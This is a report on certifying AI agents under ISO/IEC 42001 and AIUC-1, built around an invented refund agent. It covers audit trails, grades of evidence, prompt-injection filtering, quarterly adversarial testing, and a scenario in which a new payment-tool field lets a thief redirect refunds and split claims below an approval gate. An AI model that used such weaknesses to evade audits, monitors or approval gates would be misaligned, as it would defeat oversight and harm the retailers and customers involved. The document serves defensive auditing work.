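Researchers can sometimes recover part of a missing record. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each of several agents produces. After the researchers removed all the agents' names, the method still identified the right agent for 21.5% to 24.5% of the output, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. That accuracy might give an investigator a lead, but it is far too low for a certificate. The method also works only if someone built in the signal beforehand.

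An auditor can't determine from a list of refunds, even a perfect one, which version of the agent was running or whether the spending limit was on. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian propose a separate trail of approvals, tests, new versions and changes to settings, each with the person responsible. The refund vendor's trail might show who switched off the limit for an update in April and when it came back on. The researchers link the entries in a hash chain and acknowledge that checking the chain establishes completeness only relative to the stored log, so a change that nobody recorded would still be missing. An auditor should therefore compare the trail with the payment service's actual settings where possible.

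### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records by who could have tampered with them undetected. The examples in the table apply their grades to the refund agent.

| Grade | Example | Tampering that an auditor could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own summary of its refunds | None |
| 1 | A log that the vendor or its hosting company controls | Changes by the agent |
| 2 | Signed entries, with regular checkpoints that an outside witness holds | Also later changes by the vendor or host |
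| 3 | Entries from a protected computing environment that can prove which code it ran | Also entries that the provider invented from the start |

An audit gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. If the payment export is grade 2 and the approval log is grade 1, the evidence for the refund requirement is grade 1. Even grade 3 evidence is unreliable if someone compromises the protected environment.

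The *Hearsay* results suggest that these grades can't replace a second record. An outside checkpoint, as in grade 2, wouldn't have exposed aider's 28 false logs, because they were false before anyone could have made a checkpoint. Grade 3 might not have helped with SWE-agent's missing tool calls either, because SWE-agent's normal code loses those calls and the protected environment would have correctly confirmed that this code had run. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that proving which code ran doesn't prove that it behaved correctly.

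They also require a separate declaration of what each record covers, because an authentic record can still cover only part of its subject. The declaration states whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. They took the idea from a company that provides verification services. The company had hashed the content at 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 of them because it might have read only part of the content. In 74 cases, it had received exactly the maximum number of bytes its software would read. A hash of a truncated file is correct but covers only the beginning. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument doesn't depend on its figures.

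The same thing could easily happen to the refund audit. If the payment provider's software exports at most 10,000 rows, a signed export would cover only half of the 20,000 refunds and still pass every signature check. With the declaration, the auditor would know to ask for the rest. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults audits of different grades would find, but they use assumed inputs and warn readers not to treat the results as measurements.

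### Logging standards in preparation

ISO/IEC 24970 will be the international standard for logging in AI systems. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, and organisations are meant to use it with a risk management system. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, and it was still there when Zhao checked ISO's project record in September.

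The European draft, prEN 18229-1, is meant to support the logging duty in the EU AI Act. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* lists its subjects, which include how to use risk management to choose which events to log, what to log for monitoring after a system is on sale, and what to tell users in the instructions. It also refers to ISO/IEC 24970. The draft had reached the enquiry stage when Smith wrote, and the European standards bodies listed it as "under approval" at the end of September.

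Both documents could still change. If risk management determines which events a vendor logs, two vendors of similar agents may have different records, and an auditor may be able to settle a claim about one agent but not the other. A certification scheme that refers to these standards should therefore still list the fields its own requirements need.

The IETF draft on permissions discussed earlier, AI Identity Management System (AIMS), is at the earliest stage of the three. It first appeared as a working-group document in September 2026. It requires audit records to be tamper-evident and to contain seven fields. These include the action the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect. An email log could meet these requirements without naming the recipient, and it would then be impossible to tell whether the claim about March is true.

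Zhao wants the IETF to add those details to the list, and wants guidance to require a second system, such as a gateway, to record each type of consequential action, with regular comparison of the two records. The second proposal would probably help auditors more, because it addresses omissions, which tamper-evidence can't reveal. Zhao had not been able to read the ISO/IEC and European drafts, so they may already contain something similar.

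### The privacy cost of fuller logs

An outside log like the one in *Hearsay* contains everything that passes between the harness and the model. For the refund agent, that would include customers' names, addresses and whatever else they mention, such as the illness they bought a blood pressure monitor for. The approval log also reveals how quickly each employee works. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that higher grades of evidence mean more personal data in records that last longer. They recommend tamper-evident storage only for records that a conclusion depends on. Zhao similarly wants the second writer to keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention.

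This restriction barely hinders the auditor in checking the refund requirement. The auditor needs order numbers, prices, amounts, dates, a code for each card, the agent's version and the approvals, but no customer messages. Auditing a claim that the agent never misleads customers about their rights is much more intrusive, because someone has to read what the agent told them. The standard's writer could limit that reading to a random sample of conversations, with names and addresses removed, and accept a less certain result.

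Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller records under stricter access. An auditor who later receives a conversation can check that it is the original, although the log doesn't contain the text. But a hash hides short values badly. There are only 20,000 possible refund amounts up to 200 euros, counted in cents, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly and find the match. The vendor can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to each value before hashing it.

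This arrangement also makes deletion easier. The vendor can delete a conversation and its random number but leave the hash in the chain, so the rest of the log still verifies. But nobody can then audit a claim that depends on the deleted conversation, so the vendor should keep the text until the auditor has finished with the period it covers and the deadline for disputing the verdict has passed.

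## How certificates are issued under ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Suppose the refund vendor has its payment records and test results in order and wants certificates to show retailers. It could apply for one under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how it manages its AI systems, and another under AIUC-1, which covers a specific agent. Outside auditors examine the vendor for both, but only AIUC-1 requires tests of the agent's behavior.

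### Applying for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which adds rules for AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, lists the clauses of both. A certifier seeking accreditation enters the procedure it uses to meet each clause, and the board's assessors mark yes or no for each.

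The refund vendor's application must describe its sites, staff and processes, including any outsourced process that affects whether the vendor meets the standard. The vendor must also disclose whether a consultant helped with its management system and, if so, who. The certifier then checks that it has the expertise to carry out the certification. If it declines the application, it must tell the vendor why.

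Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier also asks before the audit whether the vendor will withhold any confidential material, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier can't audit adequately without that material, the audit cannot take place until the vendor grants access.

The vendor proposes the scope of the certificate and records it in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor applies. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes every significant process and risk relevant to the AI system. The refund vendor therefore shouldn't be able to include the team that writes its manuals and leave out the team that sets the agent's spending limits. The vendor's risk assessment also has to cover connections to services outside the scope, such as a language model rented from another company or a payment provider.

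Finally, the certifier calculates how long the audit must take, using a method in ISO/IEC 42006. It may divide this time among its auditors but may not reduce the total. This rule prevents certifiers from competing on price by offering shorter audits.

### Document review and main audit

The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the vendor's AI policy, risk assessment and other required documents to learn how the management system is designed and whether the vendor is ready for the main audit. For example, they might notice that the risk assessment leaves out customers who split one refund into several. They must warn the vendor about anything that could later become a nonconformity, and the vendor gets time to deal with it.

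In Stage 2, the main audit, auditors check whether the vendor follows its own policies and procedures and whether these work. They interview staff, watch them work and examine records. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, this stage takes three to nine days, sometimes longer.

In that time auditors can look at only part of what the vendor has done. Suppose the vendor's rules require a test before each new release of the agent, and two of last year's 40 releases went out untested. An auditor who picks ten releases at random will miss both 56% of the time. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the auditors to tell the vendor at the closing meeting that they worked from a sample and that their findings are therefore uncertain. The audit report must repeat the warning.

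### Nonconformities and the decision

If the auditors find an untested release, they record a nonconformity. They must name the requirement the vendor failed to meet and describe the evidence in detail. They may not suggest the cause or a solution, because they would then be judging their own advice at the next audit. If the vendor disputes the finding and the two sides can't resolve it, the auditors record the disagreement and refer it to the certifier.

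The vendor then has to analyse the cause of the fault and propose both a correction and a corrective action. The correction repairs the fault, for example by running the missing test. The corrective action removes the cause, perhaps by having the release software block any version without a test result.

How quickly the vendor must act depends on how serious the nonconformity is. A major nonconformity affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and the certifier must verify that the vendor has fixed it before issuing a certificate. If the certifier can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the vendor's plan to fix it. Two auditors could reasonably classify the same two untested releases differently. One could call them minor because 38 others went through the procedure,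 while another could call them major because an untested release might pay improper refunds for weeks. The vendor would get its certificate sooner from the first auditor.

The auditors can only recommend a certificate. Someone else at the certifier must decide whether to issue it, after a review of the audit report and the vendor's response to each nonconformity. If the vendor appeals, the certifier must assign the appeal to people who took part in neither the audit nor the decision.

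The certificate lists the vendor, its sites, the scope, the edition of the standard and the expiry date. Under ISO/IEC 42006, it must also identify the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used. A retailer can ask the vendor for that version to see which controls the auditors considered. The retailer can also ask the certifier whether the certificate is still valid, but the certifier must keep most of what it learned in the audit confidential.

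The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year before recertification, and the first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. These audits can be shorter than the main audit and cover changes, complaints, the vendor's internal audits and its response to earlier nonconformities. In the third year, the certifier audits the whole management system again.

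### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of the certifier

ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each needs:

- education or professional training at university level;
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and one year related to AI systems;
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- experience in at least ten days of auditing, or three full audits of management systems, within the past five years.

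The leader of an audit team must also have taken part in at least three earlier management-system audits, supervised by someone who has carried out at least three under ISO/IEC 42001. Few people had that experience when the standard appeared, so audits under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, count instead for up to two years after publication. A team that certifies the refund vendor in 2026 may therefore have a leader who has never audited AI management.

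The audit team as a whole must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. If the refund agent overpaid hundreds of customers in April, the team should be able to work out whether the risk assessment missed the danger or the vendor ignored its own procedure. An auditor with one year of AI experience can probably check that the vendor tests its agent for prompt injection, but may not recognise a poor test. The team can bring in technical experts for such questions, but they may only advise the auditors.

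Other rules protect the certifier's independence. The certifier may not advise the client on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or recommend specific AI products. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. ISO/IEC 42006 also prohibits outsourcing, although the certifier can hire individual auditors on contract.

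The certifier must carry insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. It covers damage caused by an organisation's breach of its duties under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006 states that this is not product liability cover, so a retailer shouldn't expect the certifier's insurer to reimburse improper refunds.

### Why the certificate describes the vendor

This procedure does not require the certifier to send the agent any false claims. The auditors may well read the vendor's own test results, but they do so to check whether the vendor tests its agent and acts on what it finds.

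The vendor also chooses many of the targets. Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors determine whether the vendor has achieved the objectives of its management system. If the refund vendor aims to keep improper refunds below 5%, measures them every month and reports 4%, the auditors can confirm that it met its objective. A retailer that can tolerate only 0.1% would consider this agent unusable, but it couldn't learn this from the certificate because the vendor's figures appear only in its internal documents.

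The American certification company UL Solutions tells customers in its *Service Terms* (2026) that its ISO/IEC 42001 service will not certify any product, application or output. The certificate does not guarantee that any particular AI system is safe, legal or effective, and it applies only to the time and scope of the assessment. UL Solutions also limits its liability to the fees the customer paid. It can examine AI systems within the scope, and customers must report material changes to them before deployment, but the certificate still covers only the management system.

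Every certificate must therefore state that it does not authorise the vendor to label products, processes or services. The vendor may not put the certifier's mark on a product or imply that the certifier approved one. The refund vendor could write "Our company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate" on its website, but not "ISO 42001 certified refund agent".

The certificate still has some value. A vendor that records incidents, analyses their causes and tests each release should produce a better agent over time, and a retailer would find it hard to check those practices itself. But the retailer needs other evidence of how often the agent fails.

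### AIUC-1 and the company behind it

AIUC-1 is supposed to provide such evidence. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched publicly in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had raised $15 million in a round led by Nat Friedman's investment firm NFDG, and that it wanted to offer insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. The standard covers six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, says AIUC developed it with the Cloud Security Alliance, the research organisation MITRE and a Stanford laboratory.

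AIUC described the current procedure in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Outside auditors assess the vendor's controls, AIUC tests the agent at regular intervals, and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the material.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the certificate | The vendor's management system, within a stated scope | An identified agent and the controls around it |
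| Who audits | The certifier's own or individually contracted auditors | An outside firm that AIUC has approved |
| Who tests the agent | The certifier doesn't have to | AIUC |
| Who decides | People at the certifier who did not carry out the audit | AIUC |
| Usual term | Three years, with surveillance every year | One year, with new tests at least every three months |

The process begins with scoping, in which the vendor chooses what the certificate will cover. Schellman, an audit firm, says vendors with several agents usually start with the riskiest, meaning those that decide most for themselves, have access to the most sensitive data or could do the most damage. But they don't have to, so the refund vendor could start with an agent that only answers questions about opening hours.

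AIUC then compares the vendor's policies, technical documents, safeguards and test procedures with the standard, and works with the vendor to close any gaps. A certifier under ISO/IEC 42006 couldn't give this help, because it may not recommend specific solutions to its clients. Schellman estimates that most organisations need four to eight weeks for the whole assessment.

The tests check for prompt injection, invented answers, unsafe tool use and data leaks. Fieldguide, a certified vendor of audit software, says the testers attack the system that customers use rather than a description of it. This is an advantage over an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. For the refund agent, it would mean testing the payment tool and the spending limit together with the language model.

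After the tests, the auditor, Sensiba, combines the results with the legal, operational and technical evidence and evaluates them against the standard. It then writes the final audit report and sends it to AIUC. The auditor's conclusion is therefore separate from the certificate, as it is under ISO/IEC 42001, although here two companies share the work.

### How much of AIUC-1 concerns behaviour?

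AIUC-1 consists of mandatory and optional requirements, each with one or more controls and a description of typical evidence. AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The 15 July 2026 release was the latest when AIUC wrote to the Financial Stability Board.

AIUC's submission maps selected parts of the standard to the Board's recommendations. Six of the requirements it lists involve testing the agent's behaviour. One covers adversarial attacks in general, and the others cover harmful outputs, requests outside the agent's task, customer-defined risks, invented answers and tool calls. Many other requirements concern the organisation, such as having plans for various kinds of failure, an acceptable-use policy, supplier checks and a review of applicable laws. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask for similar documents.

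This mixture may explain why descriptions of the certificate differ so much. Zeltser writes that AIUC-1 concerns the agent itself, whereas CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says the certificate shows that an organisation takes AI governance seriously and has implemented and tested controls. Each description fits part of the standard. Zeltser advises buyers to check whether the vendor also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

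Some of the most useful controls for a refund agent are optional. AIUC's submission uses an unauthorised refund as its example. The vendor would show the auditor which tools the agent may use, the limits on transactions and the records of tool calls. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control, which counts only if the vendor selects it. The submission also lists optional requirements for mechanisms to intervene in an agent's work and for detecting and reviewing high-risk outputs. Yet AIUC recommends to the Board that staff be able to pause an agent and that someone test whether they can. A retailer that relies on any of these optional safeguards should ask whether the vendor selected it.

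Such controls can reasonably be optional, because a standard for all agents can't require every control for every agent. A human approval step, for example, would make little sense for an agent that can refund at most 5 euros. But then the retailer needs to see the list of selected requirements as well as the certificate, much as it needs the statement of applicability under ISO/IEC 42001.

### Real-time input filtering

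Requirement B005 illustrates how far AIUC-1 determines the auditor's verdict. It calls for the vendor to use automated moderation tools to filter what users send to the agent, according to myctrl.tools' *Implement real-time input filtering*, a copy of the requirement's text from April 2026. These tools score a message for unwanted content and can block it before it reaches the language model.

B005 applies to agents that generate text, speech or images. It is optional, so a vendor can leave it out and still get a certificate. If the vendor selects it, it is checked every 12 months. A yearly check doesn't fit well with the term "real-time" in B005's title, because it provides little evidence about the rest of the year.

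The requirement has one core control and four supplemental ones:

| Control | What the vendor does | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| B005.1 (core) | Connects a moderation tool that filters inputs | Screenshot of settings, rules and thresholds |
| B005.2 (supplemental) | Explains its choice of tool and thresholds | Document |
| B005.3 (supplemental) | Informs users when it blocks their input | Screenshot of the message |
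| B005.4 (supplemental) | Logs flagged inputs | Screenshot of the logging system |
| B005.5 (supplemental) | Measures how well the filter works and adjusts it | Report or dashboard |

Two auditors looking at the refund vendor's screenshot would nearly always agree on whether it shows a filter, but they would have much less basis for judging whether the filter is any good. Suppose the tool scores each message from 0 to 1, and the vendor blocks only messages above 0.99. Hardly any message would score that high, but the screenshot would still show a moderation tool, a rule, an action and a threshold. A strict auditor could object because B005.1 suggests that thresholds should reflect the category and severity of the risk. A lenient auditor could accept 0.99 because the control sets no minimum and the vendor has to justify its choice only under B005.2, which is supplemental.

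B005.5 is the control that would reveal a useless filter. It covers false positives (harmless messages that the filter blocks) and false negatives (harmful messages that it lets through). But it is also supplemental, and it doesn't set acceptable rates. A vendor that measured its filter and found that it missed 60% of attacks would have evidence for B005.5 if it recorded the adjustments it made afterwards.

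Screenshots are also weak evidence of what happened over a year. The vendor makes them, and they record one moment. The auditor can't tell from a screenshot whether the filter was on the next day, or whether the settings belong to the live system or a test copy. AIUC-1 calls the screenshot "typical" evidence, so auditors can ask for more. Sensiba says accredited auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. An auditor who reads the threshold on the live system has better evidence than a screenshot, but still only for that day.

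The filter may also address the wrong danger. Many moderation tools detect insults, threats and similar content. A customer who politely lies about a broken kettle uses none of these, so the agent could pay the refund even if the filter works perfectly.

A standards writer could make B005 much more precise without turning it into a different requirement. For example, B005 could require the filter to block at least 950 of 1,000 planted instructions from a named test set and at most ten of 1,000 genuine complaints. It could also require a message gateway log showing that the filter processed every message from January to June. These figures are invented, and AIUC might have good reasons to choose others, but with any such figures, two auditors would have to reach the same verdict on the filter at 0.99.

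### Quarterly tests of tool calls

Under requirement D004, set out in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* (also copied in April 2026), outside experts must test the agent at least every three months by trying to make it take unauthorised actions, obtain restricted information or make decisions beyond its task. The test is mandatory for agents that automate work, so the refund vendor couldn't leave it out. The testers' report serves as evidence and must describe the risks tested, the method, the findings and how the vendor is dealing with them.

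This is far better evidence than a screenshot because someone other than the vendor has tried to obtain improper refunds and counted the successes, and the test is repeated within three months. myctrl.tools reproduces a similar mandatory requirement to test for invented answers, with the same interval.

However, D004 as copied requires the vendor only to appoint qualified testers, have them test regularly and keep records. It doesn't state a result that the agent must achieve. Suppose testers obtain 40 improper refunds in 500 attempts in March. The vendor sets a deadline for repairs, and in June the testers obtain 35 in another 500. Both reports contain everything that D004 requires. One auditor could find that the vendor meets the requirement. Another could object that an agent shouldn't hold a safety certificate if 7% of attacks on it succeed. As with the large refunds that needed approval,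 the text doesn't settle which auditor is right.

AIUC may apply its own limits when it reviews the material and decides on the certificate. In its example of the unauthorised refund, the report includes acceptance criteria (the results that count as a pass), but the example gives no figure. AIUC also asks the Financial Stability Board to encourage banks to document acceptance criteria for their tests. D004 would be easier to audit if it also required documented acceptance criteria.

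AIUC could require each vendor to set a limit on successful attacks before the test and publish it with the certificate. The retailer could then reject a limit it found too generous. The limit should probably vary by agent, since seven successful attacks in a hundred might be tolerable for an agent that recommends films but disastrous for one that moves money.

Without a published limit, the failure rates become more important. ElevenLabs, a certified maker of voice agents, says AIUC-1 produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* says vendors receive a full audit report, a certificate and a badge for their website. A retailer needs the report, not just the badge, to apply its own limit to the rates.

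Knowing the number of tests would help the retailer interpret those rates, but public descriptions are vague. Schellman refers to thousands of adversarial scenarios. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki, quotes the software company UiPath as saying that its certification involved more than 2,000 scenarios. PowerToFly mentions about a dozen risk categories for another vendor. If testers spread 2,000 runs evenly over 12 categories, each would get about 167. Even if none of those runs failed, testers could conclude only that the failure rate in that category is below 1.8%, and the limit would be higher if the scenarios resemble one another. A retailer that can accept one improper refund in a thousand would need many more test runs of the payment tool.

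Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and recommends that buyers ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest. If the refund agent did well in January and badly in July, a retailer that looked only at the certificate could miss the July result.

### Auditors and certified agents

Schellman began offering AIUC-1 audits in February 2026. It says it collects audit evidence, writes detailed reports and guides vendors through certification, while AIUC runs the technical evaluations. AIUC later granted Sensiba provisional accreditation. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British certifier BSI, describes the certificate as a combination of adversarial testing and a structured audit, with BSI auditing the operational controls. Vendors choose among the approved firms.

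The certified agents do quite different kinds of work:

- Fin answers customers' questions for other companies, so it is the closest to the refund agent.
- ElevenLabs sells agents that talk to people, and describes itself as the first voice AI company to pursue the certificate.
- UiPath sells software that automates office work.
- Fieldguide's agents help accountants and other auditors with their engagements.
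- Cursor helps programmers write code.

Most public information about these certificates comes from the vendors or from firms that sell audits, and the evidence for Cursor is second-hand. The announcements show that AIUC has certified agents in several industries, but a buyer can't use them to compare those agents. The agents can fail in different ways, such as inventing a citation in an audit file or issuing an improper refund. Each vendor also had different requirements to meet, since these depend partly on what its agent can do. A coding agent and a voice agent can both hold an AIUC-1 certificate even though testers attacked them in different ways.

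Even two customer-service agents could be hard to compare. If Fin and the refund agent passed in different quarters, their auditors may have used different editions of the standard. The vendors might also differ in whether they selected human approval. The retailer would have to compare the two audit reports, and it may not be able to see either without signing a confidentiality agreement.

### STAR for AI

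The Cloud Security Alliance, which contributed to AIUC-1, also runs its own programme, STAR for AI, which extends its older scheme for cloud services and uses a catalogue of controls for AI. In a listing on Amazon Web Services, a consultant offers to plan STAR for AI together with ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, so at least some advisers see the three as complementary.

The Cloud Security Alliance publishes instructions for auditors who apply these controls to companies that provide AI applications. Auditors should check whether the company's audit charter explicitly includes AI, whether its contracts promise compliance with particular standards or laws, and how it finds and resolves legal violations such as the misuse of data. For systems that people use directly, auditors should also check whether the company tested accessibility and usability under legal guidance.

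An auditor who followed these instructions at the refund vendor could establish that it had tested its agent and had a procedure for legal complaints. The instructions don't specify what results the tests must produce, and they don't have the auditor attack the agent, so they resemble an ISO/IEC 42001 audit more than AIUC's quarterly tests. But they are more specific than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit about what to inspect, which should make two auditors less likely to examine entirely different documents.

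## What a certificate covers and when it stops applying

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts a year and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate usually three, but a vendor may change its agent every week. The refund vendor could replace the language model or connect a new payment tool the day after an audit. The retailer can tell whether the certificate still applies to the agent only if the certificate lists what the auditors and testers examined.

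### What the certificate has to list

The refund agent's behaviour depends on many parts, and several companies control them. Its certificate would need at least these entries, which are invented:

| Item | Entry on the certificate | A change that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent 3.2 | The vendor releases 3.3 |
| Model | Name, dated version, host and safety settings | The host replaces the model |
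| Instructions | System prompt, version 14 | A new line tells the agent to favour the customer |
| Tools and permissions | Payment tool 2.1, refunds only; order lookup 1.8, read only | The agent gains permission to edit orders |
| Data sources | Order database; refund policy version 7 | Delivery dates come from a less reliable source |
| Approval gates | An employee approves refunds that take a card's total above 200 euros in 24 hours | The retailer raises the limit |
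| Deployment setting | The retailer's web chat, in English | The retailer adds telephone calls |
| Standard | AIUC-1, release of 15 July 2026, with the optional requirements selected | AIUC publishes a new release |

In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends that banks keep a similar record for their AI systems. The record would also include test dates, unresolved findings, events that call for a new assessment, and the system's current status, such as "restricted" or "suspended". AIUC calls the approved combination of tasks, users, tools, limits and approval rules the "operating envelope".

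The retailer can depart from the certified configuration without the vendor noticing. If the retailer raises the approval limit from 200 to 2,000 euros, the vendor's certificate remains valid but doesn't cover the configuration the retailer now runs. AIUC therefore wants banks to check their own configuration even when the provider is certified.

A detailed public certificate could also help attackers. Requirement B003 of AIUC-1 calls for vendors to limit what they publish about system configurations. The vendor could publish the version numbers and show buyers the full instructions and settings under a confidentiality agreement.

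### One new field in a payment tool

A change to a single item can invalidate a test result. For example, a laboratory might run 5,000 tests on version 3.2 of the refund agent. In 400 of them, a thief who knows another customer's order number asks the agent to send that customer's refund to his own card. Every attempt fails because the payment tool can only return money to the card that paid.

In May the payment provider adds an optional "destination card" field to the tool for customers whose old card has expired. The agent reads the tool's new description and starts filling in the field whenever a customer asks, so the thief now gets the money. The approval gate is also weaker, because a fraudster with three false claims of 190 euros can name three cards and keep the total on each card below 200 euros.

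The vendor hasn't changed the model, the instructions or the approval rule, and the laboratory's figures are still correct for the old tool. But those 400 runs succeeded because of a limitation that the payment provider has since removed from the tool.

If the certificate lists only "a payment tool", it will still seem to apply after the May update. Zhao proposes a way to check that the deployed agent is the one the operator documented. Records of the agent's runs must identify the model, the schema of each tool (the description of the inputs it accepts) and the version of each control, and these must match the versions in force. If the refund agent's records included the schema version, the retailer could see that refunds after the update fell outside the certificate. The retailer could not tell this from the agent's own version number, because the vendor never released a new version.

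### NIST's templates stop at the model

Vendors have no common form for documenting all of this, because the templates in NIST's July 2026 draft, AI 300-1, don't cover whole systems and have no field for an approval gate. The draft allows profiles that add fields to the templates without changing the basic ones, so a profile for agents could include tools and approval gates. If every industry wrote its own, though, two vendors might describe the same gate differently, and a retailer would struggle to compare them. Zhao asked NIST to have developers document tool schemas with the model, under matching versions, and state what determines whether an action the model requests takes effect. For the refund agent, the payment service's limit and the employee determine this, and neither belongs in a description of the model.

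AIUC-1 includes system documentation in requirement E017, but AIUC lists it as optional. A certification scheme that needs the information now will have to write its own template.

### Zeltser's objection to vendor-chosen scope

Even a complete list is of little use if it describes the wrong agent. Zeltser objects that "AI agent" has no definition, which lets the vendor choose which agent is audited and which tools, data flows and deployment context the audit covers. The refund vendor, for example, might leave out the tool that issues vouchers.

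The objection still applies to the release of 15 July 2026, whose requirements contain no definition of an agent. A week later AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board that an agent be defined as AI software that pursues a goal set from outside and can, with some autonomy, select, sequence and carry out actions. It also proposed a separate term, "agentic system", for the whole arrangement of agents, instructions, tools, permissions and human oversight. AIUC did not present these definitions as an answer to Zeltser, and there seems to be no public reply to him.

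Adding the definition to AIUC-1 would probably stop a chatbot that only recites opening hours from qualifying as an agent. But a vendor with one agent for refunds and another for booking deliveries could still have only the delivery agent certified and advertise itself as certified.

In AIUC's defence, vendors also propose the scope under ISO/IEC 42001, although the certifier must then ensure that nothing significant is missing. AIUC says it considers an agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment context when setting the scope, so it may apply a similar rule. AIUC-1 would be clearer if it required the certificate to cover every tool the agent can use in the product that customers buy.

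Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He warns that a certificate whose scope lists only "the agent" usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

### Surveillance, change notices and suspension

Under its July 2026 terms for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, UL Solutions can keep track of changes by scheduling audits beyond the yearly surveillance if the risk or a material change calls for them. It may also inspect sites unannounced. A customer that cancels or postpones an audit with less than 14 days' notice owes 75% of the quoted fee.

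Customers must report material changes before deployment, including changes to models, data, intended purpose, operating environment and important outside suppliers. UL Solutions alone decides whether a change calls for more assessment, new conditions or suspension. If a customer does not report a material change, the certificate is no longer valid and the customer must stop using it immediately.

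A milder rule might not work, even though this penalty seems harsh for late notice of a harmless change. Notice can lead to another assessment at the customer's expense, so some customers would rather not give it.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier to suspend a certificate if the vendor seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or won't allow surveillance audits at the required intervals. The certificate is invalid during the suspension, which usually lasts no more than six months. If the vendor hasn't solved the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part from its scope.

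Less is public about how an AIUC-1 certificate can end early. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says a certificate stays valid for its 12 months only with technical testing at least every three months. So a vendor that skips a test should lose its certificate, but it isn't clear what happens if the agent does badly on one.

AIUC-1 leaves the handling of changes mainly to the vendor. Under requirement E004, the vendor must define which changes need formal approval, name a person responsible for each and keep evidence of the approvals. Under C002, it must also run internal tests before such a change goes live. The published requirements don't oblige the vendor to notify AIUC or have outsiders retest the agent before the next quarterly test, although AIUC's contracts may. A UL Solutions customer must report a new model even though its certificate covers only a management system. That duty would be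 more useful to a buyer of agents in AIUC-1, which certifies the agent but doesn't list such a duty.

### Retesting by date or by change

When an agent is tested at fixed intervals, the tested version can be out of date for most of the year. If the refund vendor updates its model on the first of each month and AIUC tests the agent on 31 January and 30 April, the version tested in January is replaced the next day, and the model is updated twice more before the April test.

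AIUC could improve its timing at no extra cost by testing every third update on the day of its release. The agent would then be at most two updates ahead of the tested version, and customers would deal with the tested version for one month in three. The vendor would need 12 tests a year instead of four to keep the agent from ever running an untested model.

Retesting after a change avoids this delay, but someone has to decide which changes require a retest. AIUC's submission defines a material change as one "reasonably capable of altering" the risk, a control or an earlier assurance conclusion, among other things. Two auditors could easily disagree about whether a reworded instruction meets this definition. AIUC's long list of examples would be easier to apply. It includes changes to models, tools, permissions, approval limits and customer groups.

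AIUC-1 has a shorter list of changes that need approval. It includes the choice of model, material changes to the main prompt, guardrails and the user's workflow. For other changes, it gives a 10% rise or fall in performance on the vendor's evaluations as an example of a material change.

That figure would be far too loose for the refund agent. If a change reduces the share of correctly handled refunds from 99.9% to 99%, performance falls by less than 1%, but the number of improper refunds among 20,000 rises from 20 to 200, ten times what the refund requirement allows. A better trigger would compare each new version's failure rate with that of the certified version. If the vendor compared each version only with the one before, many small deteriorations could add up without a retest.

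Retests are cheaper if they cover only what the change could have affected. AIUC generally prefers this targeted approach when the vendor can demonstrate which parts are unaffected. For a new approval limit, this might mean repeating only the tests of large and split refunds. The effects of a new model are much harder to isolate, because it can respond differently to any request. In earlier examples, training a model to resist one type of attack made it more vulnerable to another. The savings are therefore smallest for model updates, which may also be the most frequent changes.

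Retesting on fixed dates is still useful because an agent can become less safe without any change to its software. For example, fraudsters may discover a new trick. AIUC lists changes in the threat environment as a reason for reassessment. Regular tests also give outsiders a chance to notice changes that the vendor missed or concealed.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* partly combines the two approaches by having auditors confirm that independent audits take place at least once a year and include material changes. But a change made in January might not be audited until December, after customers have used the changed system for 11 months. For agents that move money, a standard should require a retest before a material change goes live, as well as tests on fixed dates.

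### When another company controls the model

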